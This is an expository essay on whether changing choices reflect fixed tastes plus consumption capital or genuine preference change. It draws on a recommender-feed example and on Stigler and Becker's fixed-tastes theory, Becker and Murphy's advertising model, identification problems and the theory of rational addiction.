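# Stable preferences with consumption capital versus genuine preference change

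## What could explain a change in what someone chooses

People often come to want more of something after they have had some of it. Economists and philosophers disagree about how to describe such cases. On one view, best known from Stigler and Becker's theory of fixed tastes, the person's basic wants stay the same and she gains knowledge, skill or a habit. On the other view, the wants themselves change. This old dispute now also applies to recommenders, systems that select or rank items for each user, usually from the user's past behaviour. Recommenders shape much of what people watch, hear and read, so if exposure can change preferences, they are well placed to change them. It is a separate and harder question whether anyone could establish from data that this has happened, or whether "her preferences changed" is only one way of modelling what she did.

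In January, a video app user watches mostly football clips. That month her feed, the videos that the app's recommender picks for her, starts to include jazz. In April she opens the app, ignores the feed and, without being prompted, searches for a jazz pianist by name. Why did she choose jazz?

### The rival explanations

The most mundane explanation is that only her options changed, and she would have watched jazz in January too if it had been easy to find. An exposure change like this alters what a person sees or can easily get to, but does not change the person. It is still possible even though she typed the name herself, since search boxes complete words and home screens show recent videos.

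A change in the menu can also give the chooser new information, so the phrase "only the menu changed" can be misleading. *Accounting for Changing Tastes* (Jacobs, 2016), a survey of how economists explain unstable preferences, retells Amartya Sen's example of a man who accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but declines when the offer is tea or cocaine. He declines because he has learned something about his host, not because tea has dropped in his ranking. Similarly, a viewer whose feed fills with jazz may infer that people like her enjoy it, and try it for that reason.

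Perhaps she had liked jazz all along without knowing it. The economist James Mirrlees compared this to visiting the Taj Mahal. Nobody knows beforehand what it will be like, but that doesn't show that the visitor lacks firm tastes. Jacobs connects this to Charles Plott's "discovered preference hypothesis", according to which people's choices become stable and consistent once they have had enough incentive, feedback and practice. Jacobs objects that no experiment can refute the hypothesis unless it specifies how much is enough. If the viewer still wavers in April, a defender of the hypothesis can always say that she needs more time.

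Alternatively, she may have had no ranking to discover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes gaps in a ranking that reflection or experience can fill in only one way from gaps that they could fill in several ways. If jazz could have ended up above or below football, depending on which videos she happened to see first, then the feed helped create her April ranking. Herbert Simon, whom Jacobs cites on this side of the question, thought that experience "may change the pay-off function" itself.

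She may instead have become better at hearing jazz. In January she couldn't follow the tune under a long solo, and by April she can, so she gets more from the same video. Economists call this consumption capital, meaning a stock of skill, knowledge or habit that past consumption has built up and that changes what present consumption yields. If she had liked jazz all along and only discovered it later, she would have enjoyed the pianist in January on a fair first hearing, whereas a viewer who had to train her ear would not have.

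Habit is a stock too, but it tends to work in the other direction. In a common form that Jacobs sets out, a person's utility in period *t* depends on her consumption in that period, *x*ₜ, and on a habit stock, *h*ₜ, which is a discounted sum of what she consumed before:

*U*ₜ = *U*(*x*ₜ, *h*ₜ), where *h*ₜ = β*x*ₜ₋₁ + β²*x*ₜ₋₂ + … and 0 < β < 1.

Let β be one half. If she watched ten hours of jazz last week, four the week before and none earlier, her stock is 5 + 1 = 6. In these models, a larger stock lowers the utility of any given amount of present consumption because she is used to more. She may therefore watch more jazz in April and enjoy a given evening of it less than a newcomer with an equally good ear. A few weeks away from the app would shrink the stock.

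The recommender may have changed rather than the viewer. Its January picks were poor, say background music for cafés. After three months of her clicks and skips, it has enough data to find recordings that she would have enjoyed at any time, and she searches for the pianist because she liked one of those picks. Her ranking of the recordings never changed. This possibility also makes it harder to tell cause from effect. If the share of jazz in her feed rose because her first few clicks reflected a liking she already had, the app's logs will show jazz in the feed followed by jazz in the search box, although the liking came before both.

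Users can exploit this kind of learning. Perhaps the viewer is sick of angry football commentary and has worked out that a few jazz searches will push it out of her feed. She would then be searching to get the feed she prefers tomorrow, so her search would be poor evidence of which videos she prefers tonight.

Finally, she may value jazz more than she did. She might be choosing between the pianist and a football clip with nothing left to learn about either, an ear no better than it was in January, no habit to feed and no recommender to train. If she would once have picked the football and now picks the pianist, none of the other explanations covers the change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such a change valuational and contrasts it with "doxastic" change, which follows from a change of belief. For example, a shopper who stops believing that fluoride prevents cavities may stop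 preferring fluoride toothpaste, though she cares about her teeth as much as ever. If the viewer now picks jazz because she has come to believe that it helps her sleep, her change is doxastic too.

Several of these explanations can be true at once. She may have come to value jazz by training her ear, and the clicks she made while training it may have improved the recommender's picks.

### What choices can reveal

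A preference here is a comparison between options, such as ranking a particular pianist above a particular football match. "She likes jazz" doesn't state a preference in this sense because it compares jazz with nothing. A utility function represents a person's whole ranking by giving each option a number, with higher numbers for options she ranks higher. If she ranks football above jazz in January, the numbers 2 and 1 represent that as well as 200 and 1 do, because in this basic form only their order matters. Raising jazz from 1 in January to 3 in April therefore doesn't measure any growth in pleasure. It represents a change in preference only if jazz has moved above something she used to rank higher.

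Nobody can observe a ranking directly, so economists usually infer it from choices, a method called revealed preference. If she picks the pianist when the match was also on offer, they infer that she ranks the pianist at least as high. Jacobs, following the philosopher Daniel Hausman, lists several limits of this method that are serious in this case. Choices don't show how she ranks options that were not available. If she had no chance to choose jazz in January, her choices that month don't show where she ranked it, so the "before" half of the comparison is missing. The method also assumes that she correctly perceived what was on offer, which is doubtful for someone who had never heard the music.

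Suppose someone could choose between jazz and football in both January and April, and she chose football in January and jazz in April. Her ranking of the two may have changed, or she may have chosen inconsistently from the same ranking. Jacobs points out that researchers can only test stability and rationality together, because testing for one requires assuming the other.

People who chose something before are more likely to choose it again, and *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman 1981) uses urns to separate two reasons for this. Suppose each viewer has an urn of red and black balls. Every evening she draws a ball, puts it back, and watches jazz if it was red. If the urns differ between viewers but their contents never change, past jazz still predicts future jazz, because viewers who have drawn red more often tend to have urns with more red balls. Now suppose all the urns start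 out the same, but red balls are added to a viewer's urn whenever she draws red. Past jazz again predicts future jazz, but now it also causes it. Economists call this effect of past choices on present ones state dependence. Heckman calls state dependence "spurious" when lasting differences between people only make it look as if past choices have an effect.

He adds a variant that fits the viewer's case well. Every urn starts out the same, and after each draw someone replaces a random handful of its balls with new ones, whatever colour was drawn. Past choices again predict later ones, though less and less over time, and again they don't cause them. A friend's record collection or a film with a good soundtrack could have influenced the viewer in this way while the feed happened to be showing jazz.

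True state dependence does not prove that a taste has changed. By Heckman's definition, it arises when experience alters "preferences, prices, or constraints", and the extra red balls could represent a change in any of these. For example, a better ear for jazz, a habit of listening to it and a new love of it would all add red balls.

How far better data could help is a question about identification. Roughly, in Lewbel's account (*The Identification Zoo*, 2018), a quantity is identified if we would know it given unlimited data of the kind we already have, with no sampling error. If it is not identified, collecting more of the same data will not help. Lewbel stresses that whether a quantity is identified always depends on a model, meaning a set of assumptions about how the data were generated and collected.

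One of his examples carries over directly. Let the app flip a coin for each user and show jazz only to those who get heads. If *X* is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and *Y* is the number of jazz searches that a user makes three months later, then the average effect of the jazz feed on searches is

E(*Y* | *X* = 1) − E(*Y* | *X* = 0),

the mean among users who got jazz minus the mean among users who did not. The coin takes care of friends, films and prior likings, which will be equally common in the two groups on average. So the effect of the feed on behaviour is identified. But the difference in means is a number of searches. A thousand extra searches could come from trained ears or from changed values, and the coin does nothing to separate these.

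In the worst case, nothing in the data would distinguish the two explanations. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in *Identification*, call two structures (roughly, two models with all their numbers filled in) observationally equivalent when they imply the same probabilities for practically every possible set of data. In one structure, the viewer might find jazz easier to enjoy than before, and in another she might value it more. If both predict the same searches under every menu and every price, her search history cannot show which is correct. A quantity is still identifiable if it has the same value in all the equivalent structures. So what she will search for next week may be identifiable even though the change in her taste is not.

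### What counts as a genuine change

Genuine preference change can be defined as a change in a person's ranking of options that remains when the menu, her information, her skill and her habits stay fixed. The menu includes future menus, so the definition excludes changes in choice caused by steering or by a recommender that has improved its picks. The list is incomplete, since an analyst should also hold conditions such as the weather fixed. Jacobs remarks that nobody is surprised when a person's trade-off between ice cream and winter boots shifts from January to July.

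Under this definition, whether a preference has changed depends on how one describes the options. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone chooses between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks. Her preference will depend on whether she wants warmth, a shelter or a sculpture, so it is natural to say that she really ranks the results and not the materials. Dietrich and List, who work on the theory of choice, credit the economist Kelvin Lancaster with developing the idea that people's preferences over consumer goods depend on the goods' characteristics. If the viewer's options are "a jazz video" and "a football clip", her ranking has flipped. But if they are "an hour of absorbed attention" and "an hour of mild excitement", she may have preferred absorption all along and only found a new source of it.

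Something always differs between January and April, so a modeller can replace separate utility functions for the two months with a single function *u*(*v*, *s*), where *v* is the video and *s* is whatever differed. Jacobs concludes that, strictly speaking, whether preferences are stable is "a matter of definition", since even when no suitable *s* is apparent, one can suppose that a hidden one changed. He quotes a remark by Tyler Cowen that also fits this viewer, that saying listening to music changes the capacity of music to produce relaxation is not radically different from saying it changes the taste for music.

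The phrase "hold skill fixed" in the definition above is meaningful if someone can measure the viewer's skill separately from how much jazz she chooses, for instance by asking her to pick out the tune beneath an improvisation. But if "skill" just means whatever made her choose more jazz, no change could ever count as genuine, and the definition would settle the dispute by ruling out genuine change in advance.

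### Why the answer matters

On one common view of welfare, a person is better off the more her preferences are satisfied. If the viewer's ranking stayed the same, the recommender served her by this standard, because it gave her access to something she already ranked highly or would have ranked highly had she known about it. If her ranking changed, the verdict depends on which ranking is used. The jazz feed is a success by her April ranking, but by her January ranking it displaced evenings of football that she would have preferred. The better-informed ranking is the obvious benchmark, Jacobs notes, when two rankings differ only in information, but there is no obvious benchmark when the attitudes themselves can change.

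A viewer whose preferences never change can still form a habit that leaves them worse off by those preferences. A genuine change in preferences, meanwhile, is not necessarily harmful, since a good music teacher tries to produce one. John Harsanyi held in 1954 that a community has to weigh spending on people's present tastes against spending on educating those tastes. Jon Elster warned that people adapt unconsciously to what is easy to get, and that they may gain satisfaction this way while losing autonomy. His warning is relevant to video feeds, where the next video is very easy to get. A company that wants more hours of viewing can find videos that suit its users or shift its users' preferences towards the videos it has, and the number of hours watched does not distinguish between the two.

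## Stigler and Becker's theory of fixed tastes

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argued that economists should not explain behavior by changes in tastes. The title is a Latin saying that there is no disputing about tastes. Stigler and Becker took it to mean that nobody argues about tastes for the same reason that nobody argues about the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. Most people take it to mean that an argument has to stop once it comes down to taste. On Stigler and Becker's reading, an economist who says that the video app viewer has developed a taste for jazz has given up too early and should keep looking for a change in price or income.

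Stigler and Becker did not claim to have proved that tastes are fixed. They write that the thesis is about the world, so logic alone cannot establish it, and they admit that anyone could list behaviour it does not yet explain. (Their own list includes inflation and the rarity of polygyny in modern societies.) They ask readers to compare fixed tastes with changing tastes by how many useful explanations each assumption yields. A change in taste can explain any behaviour, because nothing limits which way tastes may move. Explanations based on prices are more constrained. If the price of something rises, people should want less of it, so an explanation that implies the opposite is suspect. Stigler and Becker therefore try to show that prices and incomes better explain addiction, habit, advertising and fashion, which people commonly cite as proof of changing tastes.

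This makes the thesis partly a rule about how to do research. A listener whose taste for jazz really had changed would not refute the thesis, because Stigler and Becker could say that nobody has explained her case yet.

### Commodities and shadow prices

In ordinary consumer theory, a household gets utility from the things it buys. Stigler and Becker hold that it gets utility from what they call commodities, which it makes for itself out of the things it buys. In symbols, the household maximizes

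*U* = *U*(*Z*₁, …, *Z*ₘ), where each *Z*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(*X*, *t*, *S*, *Y*).

The *Z*s are commodities, *X* stands for market goods, *t* for the household members' time, *S* for their skills and other human capital, and *Y* for all other inputs. A good dinner, for example, takes groceries, time in the kitchen and knowledge of cooking.

Nobody sells a *Z*, so it has no market price, but it has a shadow price, the full cost to the household of one more unit. If a dinner takes 6 dollars of groceries and half an hour of work, and the cook's time is worth 20 dollars an hour, the dinner costs her 16 dollars. A more practised cook whose time is worth the same might need only a quarter of an hour, so her dinner costs 11 dollars. Both face the same supermarket prices. One cook's shadow price can also fall from year to year as she gets better at cooking, even if supermarket prices don't change.

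The theory fixes only the ranking of commodities, so people's rankings of market goods such as jazz videos can still change.

### Why more music leads to more music

The economist Alfred Marshall had remarked that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. He treated this as a change in the man himself. Stigler and Becker replace the change in taste with a stock of music capital that grows with listening. Let *M*ⱼ be the amount of music appreciation that a person enjoys in year *j*, *t*ⱼ the hours she spends on music and *S*ⱼ her music capital:

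*M*ⱼ = *M*(*t*ⱼ, *S*ⱼ)

*S*ⱼ = *h*(*M*ⱼ₋₁, *M*ⱼ₋₂, …, *E*ⱼ)

Appreciation increases with both hours and capital, and capital also makes each additional hour more productive. The stock of capital depends on her appreciation in earlier years and on *E*ⱼ, her education and other training. Stigler and Becker use "addiction" for any case in which past consumption affects the stock, and they call the addiction beneficial if past consumption adds to it.

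The shadow price of a unit of appreciation is then

πⱼ = *w* / *MP*ⱼ − *A*ⱼ.

Here *w* is the value of an hour of her time and *MP*ⱼ is the extra appreciation she gets from one more hour. If an hour is worth 20 dollars and yields two units, the time for one unit costs 10 dollars. Appreciation today is also an investment, because it adds to her music capital, which will save her hours in later years. The term *A*ⱼ is the present value of those savings, and it lowers the price.

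As she listens, her capital grows and each unit of appreciation takes less time to produce, which lowers its price. But as she ages, she has fewer years left to benefit from her capital, so *A*ⱼ shrinks, which raises the price. A twenty-year-old who expects to live to eighty loses only a sixtieth of her remaining years by her next birthday, so at young ages the gain in productivity should outweigh the fall in *A*ⱼ. If the price of other commodities stays the same, the relative price of appreciation then falls and she consumes relatively more of it. Late in life the price may rise again, because she has little reason to maintain her capital.

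Her utility function *U*(*M*, *Z*), defined over music appreciation and other commodities, never changes. Stigler and Becker add that one could also describe this process as a rise in the marginal utility of an hour of music. So they agree with Marshall that the hour has become worth more to her, but they deny that her tastes have changed, because in their theory her tastes are for appreciation rather than for hours of music.

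In a simplified example that leaves out the investment term, appreciation equals capital times hours of music. Each hour costs the listener 20 dollars, including the value of her time and whatever she pays to listen. When her capital is 1, an hour yields one unit of appreciation at a cost of 20 dollars. If her capital doubles to 2, an hour yields two units at 10 dollars each.

How much more she consumes depends on her elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which she increases her consumption when the price falls by 1 percent. If it is 1.5 at every price, halving the price multiplies her appreciation by 2^1.5, or about 2.83. Since she now gets two units from every hour, her hours rise by about 41 percent (2.83 / 2 ≈ 1.41). If she began with ten hours a month, she now listens for about fourteen. With an elasticity of 0.5, her appreciation grows by a factor of only 1.41, which takes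 about 29 percent fewer hours. She then listens for about seven hours a month, though she appreciates music more than before.

In general, an extra 1 percent of capital changes listening hours by (elasticity − 1) percent. In *Demand*, a survey of research on why people consume the arts, Lévy-Garboua and Montmarquette derive this rule for consumers who do not treat listening as an investment. Exposure therefore need not make people listen more, even when it works as Stigler and Becker suppose. It must increase appreciation, but nobody records that, and a video app's logs record hours instead.

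Putting the investment term back complicates things further. *Cultural capital and demand* (Ateca-Amestoy, 2007) does this in a model with two periods, youth and adulthood. Young people buy some of their concert tickets to build up cultural capital, but adults have no such reason because they are in their last period. If a consumer's impatience exactly offsets the return on her savings, she buys fewer tickets as an adult than when young. Other assumptions about impatience make her purchases rise, although Ateca-Amestoy finds that falling purchases are more common. People who buy a lot when young still buy more than others as adults.

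Lévy-Garboua and Montmarquette also set out a rival account, learning by consuming, which keeps tastes fixed without assuming that everyone becomes more skilled. It models the idea that the viewer had liked jazz all along without knowing it. Every experience of an art form surprises people a little, pleasantly or unpleasantly, and beforehand the expected surprise is zero. If an app showed jazz to a thousand users with similar demand, Stigler and Becker's model implies that they would all gain music capital and that their listening hours would all move in the same direction. If the users were instead learning their tastes, their hours would spread apart as some found that they loved jazz and others that they couldn't stand it. Even an economist who is sure that tastes are fixed would therefore have to find out which process was at work.

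### Heroin and the elasticity test

Stigler and Becker explain harmful addiction by reversing the effect of consumption on capital. Their example is euphoria, a commodity that a person produces with heroin and "euphoric capital". Consuming euphoria today reduces the capital available tomorrow. This future loss raises the shadow price of euphoria, whereas the investment return on music lowered its shadow price. As exposure continues, capital falls, the shadow price of euphoria rises, and the user consumes less of it. But each unit of euphoria also takes more heroin to produce. If the user's demand for euphoria is inelastic, meaning that he cuts back by a smaller percentage than the price rises, his heroin use grows while his euphoria falls.

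The arithmetic of the music example also applies to heroin. The table compares a listener whose capital doubles with a heroin user whose capital halves, again leaving out the investment term.

| Elasticity of demand | Music appreciation | Hours of music | Euphoria | Heroin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +183% | +41% | −65% | −29% |
| 1.0 | +100% | no change | −50% | no change |
| 0.5 | +41% | −29% | −29% | +41% |

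In Stigler and Becker's model, heroin use grows because demand is inelastic, whereas people usually think that addiction is what makes users respond little to the price. Stigler and Becker also propose a test of whether an addiction is beneficial or harmful. If people use more of something as they gain experience of it, a high elasticity suggests that the addiction is beneficial and a low one that it is harmful. Economists could estimate the elasticity separately, from how use responds when the prices of inputs change. The answer would matter for policy, because a tax on a harmfully addictive good would mostly take money from addicts, while a tax on a beneficially addictive one would mostly reduce its use.

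The test is hard to apply to the case it should fit best. According to Lévy-Garboua and Montmarquette, many studies find that audiences for live performances respond only weakly to ticket prices. They give two reasons not to conclude from this that a growing love of opera belongs in the same class as heroin. Most of these studies average over good and bad seats, which hides some of the response to price, and demand for appreciation can be elastic even when demand for tickets is not. In their own study of theatregoers, they estimate an elasticity close to 1, with a peak of 1.47 among the most experienced. But if the elasticity that matters is the one for appreciation, researchers have to derive it from a model of how people produce appreciation, which makes the test less independent of the theory than it seemed.

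A successful test would also not show that tastes are fixed. It sorts addictions into two kinds on the assumption that a stock of capital drives them. Someone who believes heroin creates a new craving can accept that addicts respond little to its price.

"Harmful" here means only that past use lowers the stock. Stigler and Becker say that a person who uses heroin after accurately foreseeing the consequences is better off than if someone had prevented him. This claim depends on the foresight being accurate, and they offer no evidence that heroin users foresee what will happen to them.

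### Habit, custom and fashion

Stigler and Becker treat habits as a way of saving on the cost of decisions. Searching for the cheapest supplier before every purchase is costly, so it can be cheaper for a shopper to keep going back to the same shop. In their model the best number of purchases between searches is about √(2*C* / δ*p*), where *C* is the cost of a search, *p* is the price of the good and δ is the rate at which the old supplier's price rises with each purchase. If a search costs as much as one unit of the good and δ is 2 percent, she should buy ten times before searching again. They explain custom similarly. Old people have knowledge and skills suited to the world they grew up in and few years left to benefit from new ones, so they may keep to old ways even if they have the same tastes as the young. In fashion, the commodity people want is social distinction. Because distinction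 is scarce, a neighbour who gains some by wearing the new style takes some from everyone else, who must spend more to regain it. Demand for particular clothes can therefore rise and fall quickly while the desire for distinction stays the same.

### Advertising

Advertising is the case in the 1977 paper that most resembles a recommender. Someone with a stake in the outcome chooses what a person sees, and afterwards the person wants something she did not want before. John Kenneth Galbraith had argued in *The Affluent Society* (1958) that the central function of advertising is "to create desires". Stigler and Becker reply that supposing advertising changes tastes is neither necessary nor useful.

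Their argument is that what people get from a good depends on what they know about it. If someone does not know whether some berries are poisonous, the berries are not food to him. Knowledge is thus one more input into commodities, and advertising helps to supply it. In the simplest version,

*Z* = *g*(*A*, *E*, *y*) · *x*, so that π = *p* / *g*.

Here *x* is the quantity of the advertised good, *p* is its price, *A* is the amount of advertising, *E* is the household's human capital and *y* covers other influences, such as rival firms' advertising. More advertising raises *g*, the amount of the commodity that a household gets, or thinks it gets, from each unit of the good. Suppose that a bracelet costs 100 dollars and yields one unit of prestige. After an advertising campaign it yields 1.25 units, so a unit of prestige now costs 80 dollars. The buyer moves along an unchanged demand curve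 for prestige because its price has fallen. If she could also get prestige at 100 dollars a unit from furs or parties, the jeweller could raise the price of the bracelet to 125 dollars without losing her.

Stigler and Becker insist that this is more than a change of language, because it leads to new predictions. In conventional theory, a firm in a perfectly competitive market gains nothing by advertising. In their theory, the jeweller competes with every other source of prestige and can still profit from advertising. A given amount of advertising earns more when demand for the commodity is more elastic. They concede in a footnote that this last result assumes firms can set their products apart equally well however strong the competition. The prediction may fail if competition makes that harder.

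They also allow that the knowledge may be "real or fancied". Suppose an advertisement falsely tells a shopper that some berries contain vitamin C, and she buys them to prevent scurvy. She believes the price of staying healthy has fallen, and the model correctly predicts that she will buy more berries, but she is no healthier. Prestige is different, because a bracelet that everyone believes to be prestigious really is prestigious. The same *g* covers both cases, which is harmless when predicting sales but a problem when judging whether the buyer gained. Bagwell's survey *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (2003) describes a 1985 analysis of this second kind by Nichols, in which advertising benefits consumers directly by raising *g*, and only an increase in the good's price can offset the benefit. If *g* rose because of a false belief, the formula includes a gain that the shopper never gets.

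A feed can work as the jeweller's campaign does. Let *x* be the hours of jazz the viewer watches and *Z* the absorption she gets from them. A clip in which a pianist explains what his left hand is doing raises *g*, so she then needs fewer hours for each unit of absorption. A clip that persuades her that all intelligent people love jazz may raise only the absorption she expects. She might search for the same pianist in either case. Someone who accepts Stigler and Becker's theory assumes from the start that her tastes did not change, and so has to ask what the feed taught her and whether it was true.

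### Advertisements as goods and bads

Sixteen years later, Becker returned to advertising with Kevin Murphy, another Chicago economist. *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* (Becker and Murphy 1993) no longer requires advertising to supply knowledge. It puts advertisements directly into a fixed utility function, which Bagwell writes as *U*(*A*, *X*, *Y*), where *A* is advertising, *X* is the advertised good and *Y* is everything else. The advertisement and the good are complements, so more of one raises the marginal utility of the other. In Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*, an article about a later book by Becker, Murphy compares this to going to a film, which makes people want popcorn, though nobody says that the film has changed their tastes.

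An advertisement is a "good" if people would pay to see it and a "bad" if they would have to be paid to see it. Becker and Murphy object to calling advertisements taste shifters, which are terms in a utility function that raise or lower the marginal utility of something else from one period to the next. They point out that horror films and expensive cars also affect people's feelings, yet economists treat those as ordinary goods. The comparison shows that economists can describe advertising without mentioning a change in taste, but not that describing it as a change in taste would be wrong.

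Complementarity also means that having a good can make people more interested in its advertisements. Chicago Booth mentions a psychological study in which people paid more attention to advertisements for a car after they had bought it. As *An Empirical Analysis of Complementarities Between the Consumption of Goods and Advertisements* notes, people can change channels or click away from a video advertisement, so how much advertising they see depends partly on what they already want.

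An advertisement can make people worse off and still sell the product. Suppose that a woman's utility is 10 without a certain pair of shoes and 12 with them, and that paying for them lowers her utility by 4. She does not buy them, since 12 − 4 is less than 10. Then she sees an advertisement that makes her feel shabby. Her utility is now 5 without the shoes and 11 with them, so she buys them and ends up at 7. A single, unchanging utility function can produce all of these numbers, yet the advertisement has lowered her utility by 3. Becker and Murphy think that many advertisements are like this, especially on radio and television. According to Chicago Booth, they compare such advertisements to death, divorce and unemployment, which lower people's utility and often lead them to drink and smoke more. On this view, television programmes compensate viewers for watching the advertisements.

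Quiggin (2006), in *Becker and Murphy on advertising*, concludes that the model supports Galbraith in most respects. Advertising cannot inform anyone in the model, because consumers already know everything they need to. Advertisements that make people discontented with what they own sell products just as well as those that make the product more enjoyable. He also argues that most television advertising must be a bad, because broadcasters have to give away programmes to get people to watch it. The example of the woman with the shoes supports his reading. Galbraith would say that the advertisement created a want and left her worse off. Becker and Murphy can agree that she would not have bought the shoes without it and that it left her worse off, but they disagree with him about whether to call this a change in her tastes.

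Economists can measure how sensitive buyers are to price, and the two sides have made different predictions about how advertising affects it. Bagwell explains that economists who think advertising changes tastes have usually expected it to make buyers less sensitive to price. As Erdem, Keane and Sun (2007) present Becker and Murphy's argument, advertising mainly raises what people who were already close to buying are willing to pay, which flattens the demand curve and makes buyers more sensitive to price. But a real change in taste could also be strongest among people who were close to buying, so a flatter demand curve would count against one account of how tastes change, not against the idea that they do.

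Bagwell sees two limits to theories of this kind. The first is that their predictions often depend on assumptions about household production or utility that nobody can observe, so they may rule out very little. This weakens Stigler and Becker's main argument for preferring prices to tastes, because an unmeasured stock of capital leaves an economist as much freedom in explaining behaviour as a taste does. The second is that people do not choose all the advertising they see. A television viewer accepts the advertisements together with the programme, but nobody compensates a passer-by for an ugly advertisement on the side of a bus. A feed is closer to television. Opening the app shows, at most, that a user expects the whole bundle to be worth her time, not that a particular clip made her better off.

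Becker later moved away from the 1977 version. According to Russell Dabbs, he conceded that it was unsatisfactory because tastes were too important to ignore. In *Accounting for Tastes* (1996), Becker uses two stocks, personal capital from a person's own past experiences and social capital from the influence of other people. He and Murphy had already worked out how someone would plan her consumption if she knew how it would affect her later wants, in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988).

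## The theory of rational addiction

In Stigler and Becker's model, a listener treats an evening of music partly as an investment. Becker and Murphy work out what she would do if she planned all her future evenings, knowing how each one would affect the rest. They claim that even strong addictions are usually rational, meaning that addicts look ahead and maximize a utility function that never changes. They apply this claim to heroin, cigarettes, work, religion, music and television, so it covers the viewer whose feed fills with jazz.

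### The model

A person's utility at any moment is

*u*(*y*, *c*, *S*),

where *c* is her consumption of the good in question, *S* is her stock of consumption capital for that good, and *y* is her consumption of everything else. Commodities such as music appreciation no longer appear. What stays fixed is her ranking of combinations of *y*, *c* and *S*, so her choice between jazz and football can still change with her stock.

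The stock grows by what she consumes and shrinks as the effects of past consumption wear off:

d*S*/d*t* = *c* − δ*S*.

Here δ is the rate at which the stock fades. If δ is 0.3 a year and she consumes 3 units a year, her stock settles at a steady state of 10, because at that level she gains 3 units a year and loses 3.

The consumer chooses a consumption path for the rest of her life that maximizes her total utility within her lifetime budget. She discounts later utility at a rate σ, so a higher σ means she is more impatient.

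As in the 1977 theory, the full price of a unit of *c* is its market price plus the money value of any later harm to her, minus that of any later benefit. If a pack of cigarettes costs 8 dollars and does 5 dollars' worth of damage to her future health and earnings, its full price is 13 dollars. The value of these future effects depends on her plans, since a trained ear is worth more to someone who plans to keep listening.

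### When more leads to more

Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now would lead her to consume more of it later. This definition doesn't require craving, suffering or loss of control. *The protein partitioning model of body composition*, which applies the theory to biology, illustrates this kind of feedback with a person in a room full of carbon monoxide. The gas stops her blood from carrying enough oxygen, so she feels an urge to breathe. Each breath worsens the shortage and makes the urge stronger, but we wouldn't say that she is acquiring a taste for air.

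Becker and Murphy show that a good is addictive only if a larger stock raises its marginal utility, but that this is not sufficient, because the full price rises with the stock too. Each further unit of stock does more damage than the one before if the good is harmful, and brings a smaller gain if it is beneficial, as when an experienced listener has little left to learn about music. Consumption grows with the stock only if marginal utility rises by more than the full price does.

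To say exactly when this happens, they approximate utility near a steady state by a quadratic function, which also takes in any effect of the stock on earnings. One more unit of stock raises the marginal utility of *c* by α_cs. It changes the marginal value of the stock itself by α_ss, which is negative. A third coefficient, α_cc, is also negative and measures how fast the marginal utility of *c* falls as she consumes more. The good is addictive for her if

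(σ + 2δ)α_cs > −α_ss.

This condition is called adjacent complementarity. Its left side grows with impatience, because an impatient person gives less weight to the future effects of a larger stock. It also grows with δ, because those effects end sooner when the stock fades faster. The third coefficient, α_cc, affects how much her consumption responds to the stock, but not the direction of the response.

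Suppose that α_cs = 1, α_ss = −0.5, α_cc = −3 and σ = 0.05. If δ is 0.3, the left side is (0.05 + 0.6) × 1 = 0.65, which is more than 0.5, so the good is addictive. If δ is 0.2, the left side is 0.45 and the good is not addictive, although the utility function is the same. In both cases a larger stock makes another unit of the good more valuable to her. But when δ is 0.2, the stock fades more slowly and she responds to a larger stock by consuming less, which an observer might mistake for a loss of interest.

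Impatience can also make the good addictive. With δ at 0.2, this happens once σ exceeds 0.10. Becker and Murphy suggest that even people who do not discount the future behave as if σ were roughly one divided by the years they have left. On that approximation, such a person with this utility function could become addicted in her last ten years. They add that other things are rarely equal, since old and young people differ in health, for example, and people who reach old age are less likely to have strong harmful addictions.

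### Stable and unstable habits

Suppose a feed full of jazz pushes the viewer's stock above its steady-state level, and the feed then returns to normal. The table shows what happens next in the two cases above and in a more extreme one, in which she is very impatient (σ = 0.5) and the stock affects marginal utility more strongly (α_cs = 1.2).

| Case | (σ + 2δ)α_cs, compared with 0.5 | Effect of one extra unit of stock on yearly consumption | Excess stock |
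|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, δ = 0.2 | 0.45 | −0.03 | halves in 3.0 years |
| Patient, δ = 0.3 | 0.65 | +0.09 | halves in 3.3 years |
| Impatient, δ = 0.3, stronger effect | 1.32 | +0.38 | doubles in 8.7 years |

A steady state is stable if she returns to it after a disturbance, as she does in both patient cases, though addiction slows her return. With δ at 0.3, fading alone would halve any excess stock in 2.3 years, but her consumption keeps adding to it. In the impatient case the steady state is unstable. Her consumption keeps growing if her stock starts slightly above it, and falls towards zero if her stock starts slightly below.

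Becker and Murphy need unstable steady states to explain addictions that keep getting worse. But in their equations, if utility is concave (roughly, a mixture is better than the extremes), the distance from an unstable steady state cannot grow faster than half of σ, the rate at which a person discounts the future. With σ at 0.05, that is 2.5 percent a year. A rapidly escalating addiction therefore requires either a very impatient person or utility that is not concave.

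A more realistic utility function can have two steady states, a low unstable one and a high stable one. Few people then remain light users, because most drift towards either abstinence or heavy use. Becker and Murphy say that cigarette and cocaine consumption follow this pattern, whereas people's drinking varies more continuously.

Temporary events can then have permanent effects. In one of Becker and Murphy's examples, a soldier in Vietnam takes heroin under extreme stress. By the time he comes home, his stock has passed the unstable level, so he keeps using, though he would have ended up abstinent if he had never gone. Most veterans with addictions stopped after they returned, but many did not. A few months of jazz in a feed could affect a viewer similarly. If she were still listening years after the feed had gone back to football, her utility function might still be the one she started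 with. This possibility matters for experiments that pay people to do something for a while and then end the payments.

### Tolerance and cold turkey

Harmful addiction in this model includes tolerance, meaning that the same amount of the good satisfies a person less the more they have consumed in the past. Suppose a new smoker's utility is 10 on a day without cigarettes and 11 on a day with them, while a long-term smoker's is 4 without them and 8 with them. Cigarettes add four times as much utility for the long-term smoker, but she is still worse off with them than the new smoker is without them. Her demand for cigarettes can therefore grow without her enjoying smoking more than she used to.

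The 1977 account relied on inelastic demand for euphoria to explain why heroin use grows. In the 1988 model, use grows because of adjacent complementarity, and addicts should respond strongly to prices in the long run. When a price rises permanently, people consume a little less, which lowers their stock and leads them to consume even less. In the patient example with δ at 0.3, a permanent price rise eventually reduces consumption by 1.9 times as much as it would if the stock had no effects. With δ at 0.2, the reduction is only 0.75 times as large.

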